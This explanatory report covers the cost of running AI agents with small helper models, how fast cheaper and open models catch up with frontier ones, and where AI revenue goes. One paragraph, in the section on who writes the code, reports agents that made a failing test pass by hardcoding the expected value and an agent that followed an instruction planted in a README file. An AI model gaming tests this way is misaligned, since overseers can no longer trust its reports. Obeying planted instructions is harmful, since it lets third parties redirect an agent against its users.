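According to the instruction, each step requires rereading the whole conversation, so the cheapest plan is the one in which the lead takes the fewest steps. The lead should delegate investigation and testing but make the code changes itself. It should also ask for reports of at most 150 words, keep no separate task list, and check any fact that a fix depends on. Gu and Lin tested the instruction and the helpers separately on DeepSWE. The costs in the next table cover only Sol.

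| Model running the subagents | Instruction | Solved (of 50) | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | no | 29 | 100% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | no | 28 | 55% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | no | 22 | 51% |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | yes | 34 | 60% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | yes | 29 | 33% |
| MiniCPM5-2B | yes | 30 | 34% |

Gu and Lin attribute about three-fifths of the saving to the instruction, because it cuts the cost to 60% of the original before the small helper cuts it to 33%. That split depends on the order of the changes. If the 27-billion-parameter helper is added first, it cuts the cost to 55% by itself and accounts for two-thirds of the saving.

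The instruction clearly matters for the weaker helper, the 2-billion-parameter model. Without the instruction, the agent with this helper solved seven fewer tasks than Sol did with its own subagents, probably because the lead model gave the helper some of the main coding work.

With the instruction and its own subagents, Sol solved 34 of the 50 tasks. With the same instruction and small helpers, it solved four or five fewer. A difference that small could easily be luck, but this is the fairer comparison, and it leaves open whether using small helpers reduces the number of tasks solved. Small helpers are still cheaper per solved task. Including the helper, each solved task costs about $1.39 with Qwen, $1.86 with Sol as its own helper and $3.64 with the default setup.

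### Who writes the code

Under Gu and Lin's instruction, the large model does the coding. They also cite a 2026 study of coding teams, in which Samway and colleagues found that cheap models were worth using as planners but not as implementers.

*How to cut the cost of running AI agents* (Mane, 2026) describes nearly the opposite arrangement. Mane, a software engineer at Philo, uses a frontier model to plan and review, a rented open-weight model to read large codebases, and a local 27-billion-parameter model to write the code. When Mane had already described a change, the local model applied it nearly as well as a frontier model.

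The disagreement may be about how much work remains once a task has been described. Under Mane's test, a cheap model can do a step if someone can write the acceptance check before the step runs. Otherwise the step needs judgement and goes to the frontier model. In long tasks like those in DeepSWE, much of the difficulty is in working out what to change, so a lead model that hands over the coding too early leaves the smaller model to make those judgements.

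The small model shouldn't evaluate its own work either. Mane set up a task that should have ended with a failing test. In 10 of 13 configurations, all using models from one family, the agent made the test pass by writing the expected value into the code. In a separate trial, an agent followed a harmless instruction planted in a project's README file 16 times out of 20. This is one engineer's experience, but it shows why the lead in Delegent has to verify important facts.

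Review can also use up the saving if the frontier model reads everything the cheap model read, because it processes the same tokens at a higher price. Mane therefore gives the reviewer only the finished change and its specification, which are usually far shorter than the material needed to produce them.

### A small model in charge

A small model can also direct larger ones. In NVIDIA's ToolOrchestra (2025), an 8-billion-parameter orchestrator chooses at each step whether to call an ordinary tool, such as web search, or a larger model. Its training rewarded correct answers and low cost.

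Anthropic sells a related arrangement, which Anthropic's *Advisor tool* describes in detail:

1. A cheaper model, the executor, starts the task and uses the tools.
2. When it needs guidance, it calls a stronger model, the advisor.
3. Anthropic's servers send the advisor the whole conversation so far.
4. The advisor, which has no tools, returns a plan or correction, typically 400 to 700 tokens long.
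5. The executor reads the advice and continues.

The advisor writes short replies but still has to read the conversation. Anthropic can cache that input, which saves money from about the third consultation. The method suits long tasks in which most steps are mechanical but a good plan is crucial.

Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* (2026) reports that Haiku 4.5 scored 41.2% with an Opus advisor and 19.7% alone on BrowseComp, a test of finding obscure facts on the web. The pair scored 29% lower than Sonnet alone but cost 85% less per task. On software bugs in nine programming languages, an Opus advisor raised Sonnet's score by 2.7 percentage points and cut its cost by 12%. Some of that saving may have come from turning off hidden reasoning, which Sonnet used only when it worked alone.

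Anthropic doesn't publish the sizes of these models, so "small" here refers only to their lower prices. The executor chooses each step and when to call the advisor, but the overall plan may come from the advisor.

A weaker model may not detect that it needs help. In Anthropic's tests, when Haiku 4.5 hadn't consulted the advisor in its first turn, a reminder to do so raised its success rate by about 7 points. But on tasks where executors normally waited until at least the seventh turn, an early reminder was associated with a drop of 3 to 4 points, perhaps because they consulted the advisor before they had gathered enough information about the problem.

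Crosley's *The Protege Pattern* describes a study in which a 7-billion-parameter coding model learned through training when to consult a frontier model, which it did about four times per task. The frontier model used 11% of the tokens, and a task cost 13 to 15 cents, compared with 54 cents to $1.24 for the frontier model alone. Crosley's "8.2x" saving is based on the $1.24 figure. At 54 cents, the saving is about fourfold.

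### Small models inside a large model's call

In speculative decoding, a small model helps a large one write a single answer. The small model drafts the next few tokens, and the large one checks them all in one pass and keeps those before the first mistake. It then adds one token of its own. If it accepts each drafted token with probability *a*, a draft of *k* tokens produces on average

$$\frac{1-a^{k+1}}{1-a}$$

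tokens per pass. With four drafted tokens and an 80% chance of acceptance, that is 3.4 tokens instead of one. A bad draft wastes time but doesn't reach the user, whereas a cascade can pass on a small model's mistake.

*The Most Efficient Single-Chip Processor for the Next Token* (Manohararajah and Thangarasa, 2026) lists other small models that work alongside a frontier model, including some that screen prompts and answers for safety and some that choose the next tool. Both researchers work for Exstill, which is designing a chip for such models. In their simulations, a drafting model on that chip made large open models up to 6.6 times as fast for a single user, but nobody has manufactured the chip yet. Drafting doesn't normally appear as a separate call on a customer's bill, so a count of billed calls leaves out some of the work that small models do.

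### What the coding products do by default

By late 2026, users of the leading coding agents could give subagents a cheaper model, but by default subagents mostly ran on the large one. According to Anthropic's documentation, a Claude Code subagent runs on the same model as the conversation that starts it unless someone chooses another. This includes Explore, the built-in subagent for searching code, which does the kind of work that Gu and Lin gave to a 2-billion-parameter model. But when the main conversation runs on Fable, Anthropic's most capable generally available model, Explore often runs on Opus, which is still a large model by price.

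Users can set Explore to run on Haiku instead, and Claude Code sends some minor jobs to Haiku by default, as Gu and Lin note. Anthropic describes a common pattern of planning with Opus and carrying out the plan with Sonnet. But each switch between models in the same conversation loses the cached input.

OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, has a similar default. A subagent inherits the lead's model and reasoning effort unless the user or a configuration file sets them, according to OpenAI's documentation from September. OpenAI suggests GPT-5.6 Terra, a cheaper model than Sol, for lighter work such as exploring code and reviewing large files. In an earlier guide, *Subagents*, OpenAI wrote that Codex could choose the model itself and might pick GPT-5.4 mini for a quick scan.

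The code editor Cursor seems to have made the same change. According to a reply in the forum thread *Cursor Agent ignores Opus 4.6 Max when using subagents*, the built-in subagents intentionally used faster models to save time and money. In what appears to be a later thread, *Subagents are spawned with old models (opus 4.5, sonnet 4.5)*, subagents that explore code inherit the lead agent's model by default.

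Customers who have chosen an expensive model may object when a cheaper one does part of the work, as the title of the first Cursor thread suggests. Model developers also earn more when subagents run on large models. Whatever the reason, Garg, Nitin and Huang, in *Terminus-4B*, likewise describe frontier models as the typical choice for subagents. They trained a 4-billion-parameter model to replace frontier models for running terminal commands.

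### Which forecast this supports

NVIDIA's researchers guessed that small models could take over 40% to 70% of an agent's calls. In Delegent, the 27-billion-parameter helper cut calls to the large model by 61% on SWE-bench Verified, 67% on SWE-bench Pro and 74% on DeepSWE. The helper didn't take over all of those calls, because some disappeared when the lead stopped keeping a task list. But the guess now looks reasonable for coding, and the 2-billion-parameter model did nearly as well without the specialised training that NVIDIA's researchers recommended.

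The large model still accounts for most of the spending and makes the main decisions. On DeepSWE, the 27-billion-parameter helper made 64% of all calls but would have accounted for only 13% of the cost at market prices. The large model chose what to delegate, decided whether to believe the helper's reports and wrote the final patch.

Delegent also gives little support to the idea that small models could replace the large one. On a sample of 30 DeepSWE tasks, the 27-billion-parameter model solved five by itself and the 2-billion-parameter model solved none. Voting among several runs of the smaller model would probably have helped little, because it had produced no correct patches to choose from.

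The lead model's ability seems to matter much more than the helper's. Replacing the 27-billion-parameter helper with the 2-billion-parameter one changed the number of DeepSWE tasks solved from 29 to 30. Replacing Sol with Opus 5.5 as the lead raised the average number solved from 29.5 to 38, although Opus also ran at a higher reasoning setting.

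## 2026: how far cheaper models trail, and where the money goes

The best lead models for an agent are expensive at first, but within months someone usually sells the same ability for much less. A developer who can't afford one could wait, if an older level of ability is good enough for the job. Researchers disagree about whether the best models will stay ahead indefinitely or cheap ones will eventually be almost as good.

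### Ability spreads, but the leaders move on

Pilz, Heim and Brown (2023), in *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities*, expect the leaders to stay ahead. Training gets cheaper because chips do more operations per dollar and because better algorithms need fewer operations. If a developer spends *i* dollars, the performance is

$$p=f_a\big(f_h(i)\big)$$

where *f*<sub>h</sub> converts dollars into operations and *f*<sub>a</sub> converts operations into performance. Both improve every year. Training a program to recognise photographs from the ImageNet collection with 93% accuracy cost over $1,000 in 2017 and $5 in 2021.

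These improvements let more people reach a given level of performance, which Pilz and colleagues call the access effect. Anyone who spends the same amount as before also gets a better model, which they call the performance effect. A large company might be the first to train a model with a new ability. A smaller company can afford to train a similar one a few years later, and eventually an individual can, but by then the large company has a much better model.

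The leaders lose their advantage only where performance has a ceiling. Programs have read handwritten digits with over 99% accuracy since the early 2000s, so a bigger budget improves accuracy very little there. In direct competition, such as trading or a lawsuit, the side with even a slightly better model can win most of the reward. Leaders can also increase their spending faster than others and keep their best methods secret.

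The forecast by Pilz and colleagues describes the years since 2023 well, but it can't be scored because they set no deadline. It is mainly about who can train a model, but most people who build agents rent or download one.

### A training budget of $1,000

In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argue that models with small budgets, which they call "meek", will eventually close the gap with the leaders. They expect the leaders' extra spending to bring less and less improvement, while meek models keep benefiting from better chips and algorithms.

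They compare a developer who always spends $1,000 on training with a leader who starts at $1,000 and spends 3.57 times as much each year. At the start, $1,000 buys about 10<sup>20</sup> operations. Loss depends on compute *C* through a version of the Chinchilla law:

$$L=1070\,C^{-0.155}+1.7$$

Each year better hardware multiplies the effective compute of both developers by 1.4 and better algorithms multiply it by 2.8, for a total of 3.92. The leader's growing budget raises that to 14. After *t* years, the difference in loss is

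$$\Delta L=0.85\left(3.92^{-0.155t}-14^{-0.155t}\right)$$

| Years | Leader's spending on training | Difference in loss |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | $3,600 | 0.12 |
| 3 | $45,000 | 0.20 |
| 10 | $340 million | 0.09 |
| 20 | $110 trillion | 0.01 |

The gap is widest after a little over three years and then shrinks, even though the leader's budget keeps growing. The $110 trillion in the last row is impossible, since it is roughly the size of the world economy. Gundlach and colleagues also tried cases in which the leader's spending slows or stops growing after five years, and the gap changed little.

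The timing is much less certain than the shape of the curve. With the exponent from the 2020 scaling laws, the gap keeps growing for about ten years. The assumed growth in spending looks reasonable so far. According to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, though these figures cover more than training.

Someone who only wants to run a model catches up much faster. Gundlach and colleagues assume that the cost of running a model of given quality falls ninefold a year, so the same money runs a model nine times as large. Under the Chinchilla rule, such a model takes 81 times as much compute to train. Better training algorithms multiply that by 2.8, so the effective training compute behind the model this user can afford grows about 227-fold a year, compared with 14-fold for the leader. At these rates, the user can soon afford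 the best model available.

Their own data gave mixed support. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU exam, the best models priced at 50 cents to $1 per million tokens had nearly caught up with the best overall by 2025. When the researchers sorted models by parameter count instead, the gap seemed constant or growing. For models with 7 billion parameters, they expect the gap in training to start closing around 2027, so it is too early to check that forecast.

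### Why the choice of measure matters

Gundlach and colleagues raise the main objection themselves, which is that loss measures how well a model predicts a fixed body of human text. A model that learns by practising tasks can go beyond that text, and its gains may not level off at the same point. Two models with almost the same loss can also differ in an important skill, such as arithmetic, that few tokens depend on.

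The same research group at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology narrowed its claim in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (Fogelson, Brown and colleagues, 2026). The paper proves that if a measure has a maximum, such as 100% on a test, the gap eventually disappears as long as the compute behind the cheaper models also keeps growing exponentially. If the measure has no maximum, the gap usually lasts, closing only if the measure grows more slowly than the logarithm of the logarithm of compute, which is extremely slow.

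The length of task that an agent can complete has no maximum. If each step fails with probability ε and any failure ruins the task, the agent has an even chance of completing about

$$n\approx\frac{0.69}{\varepsilon}$$

steps. Suppose a cheap model fails on 1% of steps and an expensive one on 0.1%. They can complete about 69 and 690 steps. Some years later the cheap model fails on 0.1% of steps and the expensive one on 0.001%. Their accuracy per step now differs by only 0.1 percentage points instead of 0.9, but the expensive model can complete about 69,000 steps and the cheap one 690.

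The two models would be nearly equal for a company that needs single requests sorted correctly, but further apart than ever for one that wants a month-long project completed. The same split has already happened in chess, where the best engines may still be improving, but a program on any cheap phone can beat the world champion. The gap between engines no longer matters to someone who only wants to beat a person.

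These results apply to the long run. Fogelson and colleagues warn that even where the gap must eventually close, it can widen for years first.

### Ability per parameter

*Densing Law of LLMs* (2024) offers a more direct measure of how quickly small models improve. It defines a model's density by comparing it with a reference family of models:

$$\text{density}=\frac{\text{parameters a reference model would need for the same score}}{\text{parameters the model actually has}}$$

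On reasoning tests, density doubles about every 3.5 months, so it grows nearly 11-fold a year. At that rate, a model with about 9 billion parameters can match today's 100-billion-parameter model in a year. Density is a relative measure, because nobody can measure a model's ability in absolute terms, and it depends on the tests used.

The law doesn't hold for stored facts, which newer open models recall no better than older ones of the same size. Under the law, scores on Li's test should have risen by about 15 percentage points a year, but they rose by less than two, which was statistically indistinguishable from no change.

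In August 2025 Epoch AI reported that the best open models that can run on a consumer graphics chip were a year or less behind the frontier on four measures, including two exams and a ranking based on people's votes. The densing law predicts a similar lag. If GPT-4o had 200 billion parameters, a model with 19 billion should have matched it a year later.

But the return of very large models could make this lag longer. Matching a 200-billion-parameter model with a 20-billion-parameter one takes a little over three doublings of density, or about a year. If Claude Mythos 5 has 10 trillion parameters, which is only a guess, matching it with 20 billion would take nine doublings, or more than two and a half years. Small models may catch up sooner because they can look facts up, but the skills needed for the most demanding agent tasks may be harder to fit into a small model than those needed for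 exam questions.

### Thirteen times cheaper a year

Price is a better guide than size to what most customers can use. Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*, looked for the cheapest way to reach a given score on five tests of mathematics, science and games such as chess. The cost fell by 47% a quarter on average, and

$$\frac{1}{(1-0.47)^4}\approx 13$$

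so it falls about 13-fold a year. In January 2025, OpenAI's o3 could score 75% on GPQA Diamond, an exam in PhD-level science, for about 30 cents a question. Less than 18 months later, GPT-5.6 Luna reached the same score for four hundredths of a cent.

Prices fall fastest just after a model first reaches a new score, at 66% a quarter, and the decline slows to 32% a quarter two years later. Roodman and Bye suggest that companies can briefly charge extra for a new level of ability before competitors and better technology bring the price down. Prices fell more slowly for games than for mathematics. One reader commented that prices may also have fallen partly because investors were covering the companies' losses.

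The average rate gives a rough idea of how long a buyer on a budget has to wait. Someone who can pay only one *r*th of the price of the best model has to wait about

$$t=\frac{\ln r}{\ln 13}\ \text{years}$$

which is 11 months if the best model costs ten times too much and almost 22 months if it costs a hundred times too much.

Cheaper models can catch up much sooner. In November 2026, Artificial Analysis reported that GPT-6.2 Sol matched the overall score of GPT-6 Astra at about 15% of the cost per task, two months after Astra's release. OpenAI hasn't published the size of either model, so this result doesn't show that a small model caught up.

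Sol, Luna and o3 all come from OpenAI, so the same company sold both the expensive version and the cheap one. The economist Alex Tabarrok gives this as one reason open models threaten the leading laboratories less than it seems (*The Price of Intelligence is Falling Rapidly*, 2026). A free model may match last year's best, but by then the laboratory has cut the price of that ability too.

### What customers pay per task

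Few customers see their bills fall 13-fold. *The Price of Intelligence* (Zhu, 2026) measures price changes over 2025 and 2026 using 21,024 posted prices for 3,208 models. The price of a given model fell only about 10% a year. After adjusting for the quality of the models on sale, Zhu found a fall of about 52% a year. The price of a completed task stopped falling because reasoning models used so many more tokens.

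The difference from Epoch AI's figure comes largely from what each study measures. Roodman and Bye track the cheapest model that reaches a fixed score at any given time, while Zhu tracks prices across the market. Zhu's estimate is also sensitive to the choice of tests. Excluding tests whose questions may have leaked into training data changed the yearly rate by two-thirds, though it hardly changed the ranking of the models.

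*The Price of Progress* (2025) reports that the cost of reaching a fixed score fell 5- to 10-fold a year, while the cost of running the best models on the tests rose 3- to 18-fold a year. Spending therefore rises for customers who always want the best model, even as it falls sharply for those satisfied with a fixed level of performance.

This weakens one part of the case for meek models. Gundlach and colleagues are right that a fixed budget buys more ability every year, but the best models are becoming more expensive to use, so the budget needed to keep up with them is rising.

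### How far behind open-weight models are

Raschka's figure of 93 days for Kimi K3.1 Pro on 3 December depends partly on the date. The model was 64 days behind when Moonshot AI released its parameters on 4 November, and the lag grew to 93 days because no better open model came out in the next 29 days. On the same measure, the lag at release was 71 days for Llama 3.1 405B, 130 for DeepSeek-R1 and 95 for Kimi K3, with no clear trend. The true lag may be longer, because laboratories often have better models that they haven't released.

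*How far behind is open-source AI?* uses a different index of ability and finds a larger change in open models' lag, which fell from almost ten months in December 2024 to between two and three and a half months by mid-2026. Of the 324 open models it tracks, only 23 were better than every open model before them. A few exceptional releases therefore account for the short lag, and the typical open model is much further behind.

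The lag is longer in some fields. Barry finds in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that GLM-5.3, the best open model at cybersecurity in October 2026, scored as well as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* also lists a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about furniture assembly photographs.

Even a short lag in months can correspond to a large difference in ability when the leading models are improving quickly. In the first months of 2026, the average lag on Epoch AI's general index was four months, which equaled eight points, about the same as the gap between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. According to Epoch AI, the best models had gained 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that pace eight points would take nearly seven months. Progress in early 2026 was probably faster than usual or came in larger jumps.

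Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) measures the lag in task length, where Fogelson and colleagues expect a lasting gap. Mozilla estimates that open models are 4.4 months behind and that the best closed models can complete tasks 1.74 times as long. If the lag stays the same while task lengths keep doubling, the difference in hours will grow without limit. But Mozilla also finds that task length is doubling faster for open models, every 3.9 months instead of every 5.5, so they were catching up on this measure too. Mozilla campaigns for open software, and a trend based on a few recent models could easily change.

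None of this shows that small models are catching up, because open models can be very large. Kimi K3.1 Pro has about 3 trillion parameters, and Amazon's Ergo, which Raschka ranks as the best American open model, has 1.1 trillion. The open-weight lag measures how long closed laboratories can keep an ability to themselves, while the lag on consumer hardware measures how long it takes to fit that ability into a small model. Open models also aren't always very cheap. In September 2026, Mozilla found that the best one scored three points below the leader on Artificial Analysis's index and cost 60% as much.

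### Who gets the tokens and the revenue

Public market figures usually sort models by company, licence or purpose, which makes it hard to tell how much work small models do. Open models do a great deal. Fireworks, which hosts them, handled 40 trillion tokens a day in August 2026, about twice the volume of OpenAI's API at the end of March, according to Cloutier and colleagues.

That comparison has several problems. The two figures are five months apart, and OpenAI's volume may have grown a lot in that time. OpenAI's API figure also leaves out ordinary use of ChatGPT. Fireworks hosts very large open models as well as small ones, so its total is weak evidence of how much small models are used. Token counts also treat cached input tokens the same as output tokens, which cost many times more.

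Revenue is much more concentrated. *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026) estimates that by August 2026 OpenAI was earning more than $40 billion a year and Anthropic about $65 billion, for a total of $105 billion. The newsletter Exponential View put the whole generative AI industry's revenue at around $175 billion in June, and You and Bye describe it as approaching $200 billion. The two companies therefore had between half and three-fifths of the industry's revenue.

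The range is wide partly because the dates don't match and the companies count revenue differently. When a customer buys through a cloud provider, Anthropic records the full price and OpenAI records only its own share, which makes Anthropic look larger by comparison.

Every other company that mainly develops models had revenue below $1 billion a year in the latest figures You and Bye cite, which date from late 2025 or 2026. That group includes the Chinese laboratories behind most of the best open models. Their models are often free to download, and a company that runs one on its own computers pays the developer nothing, so revenue understates how much people use open models.

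The spending totals for OpenAI and Anthropic include their cheaper models, so they don't show how much customers spend on large models. Gartner estimates that specialised models will receive 17% of spending in 2026, but a specialised model can be large, so that figure doesn't show how much goes to small models.

In Interconnects' *My bets on open models, mid-2026* (2026), the researcher Nathan Lambert predicts that open models' share of the API market will grow in repetitive automation tasks, and that this will attract investment in efficient models for particular fields. The forecast is too vague to score because it gives a measure but no number or date. NVIDIA's researchers expected something similar of small models, but the models Lambert describes don't have to be small, only open and efficient.

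### How lower prices can raise spending

OpenAI's and Anthropic's combined revenue grew from $30 billion a year at the start of 2026 to $105 billion a year by August, while the price of a given level of ability kept falling. In the nineteenth century, the economist William Stanley Jevons observed that more efficient steam engines had similarly led Britain to burn more coal, because steam power became worth using in many more places. CatalystNeuro's *What Happens When the Cost of Intelligence Drops 100x* applies the same idea to AI.

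Suppose a company pays 10 cents a page to have a model check its 10,000 most important pages of contracts, for a total of $1,000. When the price falls to 1 cent, the company decides to check all 300,000 of its pages and pays $3,000. In general, if use changes with price *P* as *P*<sup>−*e*</sup>, total spending *S* follows

$$S\propto P^{\,1-e}$$

and rises when the price falls as long as *e* is greater than one. With *e* at 1.5, a 13-fold fall in price raises spending 3.6-fold. With *e* at 0.5, it cuts spending by 72%.

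This effect explains only part of the companies' growth, because customers also bought better models for new kinds of work. You and Bye suggest that much of the growth in 2026 came from coding agents, which became good enough for many more jobs around the release of Claude Opus 4.5 in late 2025. Agents also use far more tokens than chatbots. If no better models had appeared, falling prices might well have reduced the companies' revenue.

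Spending is therefore a poor test of whether small models are succeeding. If small models take over the contract checks and their price falls so far that the company spends less on them, their share of spending drops just when they are most useful. If the company then spends its savings on a frontier model to negotiate the contracts, the large model's share rises even though small models still do the checking.

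### When the best model is worth its price

Customers often keep paying for the best model after a cheaper one has become adequate. Lambert says in Interconnects that he does this himself, although he also expects huge savings once an open model can do a given task. He says open models are in "perpetual catch-up" because the best closed models keep making new and more valuable tasks possible.

The cost of mistakes is another reason. Suppose a large model costs *b* per task and succeeds with probability *q*, a small one costs *s* and succeeds with probability *p*, and each failure does *H* dollars of harm. The large model is the better choice when

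$$H>\frac{b-s}{q-p}$$

If the large model costs 50 cents a task and is right 99% of the time, while the small one costs 2 cents and is right 95% of the time, the large model is worth its price whenever a mistake costs more than $12. An error in a supplier's invoice could easily cost that much, while a badly sorted email usually wouldn't.

Making the small model cheaper hardly changes the result. Even if the small model were free, the large one would still be worth paying for when a mistake costs more than $12.50. A small model that is already cheap gains customers mainly by becoming more reliable, and Fogelson and colleagues calculate that halving the error rate takes about 90 times as much training compute under the Chinchilla law. Cutting the large model's price matters much more. If it fell to 15% of the original, as in the comparison between GPT-6.2 Sol and GPT-6 Astra, the large model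 would be the better choice whenever a mistake costs more than about $1.40.

The formula assumes that nobody catches the mistakes. Cheap checking reduces the harm and makes the small model more attractive.

### Large models and large companies

Several companies can now build a model close to the best. Stanford HAI (2026), in its yearly AI Index, reports that in March 2026 the top models of Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI were within 25 points of each other in a ranking based on users' votes. The ranking uses the Elo system from chess, in which a model that leads by *d* points should win a fraction

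$$\frac{1}{1+10^{-d/400}}$$

of its comparisons. Anthropic's 22-point lead over OpenAI means that users should prefer its model 53% of the time, and its 79-point lead over DeepSeek means 61%. Short chats don't test the long tasks on which the best models differ most, so the ranking probably makes the companies look more equal than they are.

Revenue is therefore concentrated in OpenAI and Anthropic for reasons besides a lead in ability. Pilz and colleagues predicted that leaders could keep their customers after losing their technical advantage, for example by building models into products that people already use. Consistent with this, Cloutier and colleagues preferred Claude Fable 5 to the higher-scoring Kimi K3, partly because of the products around Fable 5.

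Small models could also take over most of the work without making the market less concentrated. OpenAI sells Luna and the mini models, Anthropic sells Haiku, and Google sells Flash-Lite, all of which are small at least by price. If every Claude Code user switched from Opus to Haiku, all of their spending would still go to Anthropic and its cloud partners.

The opposite could happen with a very large open model. If the same users moved to Kimi K3, every call would go to a model with 2.8 trillion parameters, but dozens of hosting companies could compete to serve them. Large models would then do most of the work, but no single company would collect most of the revenue.
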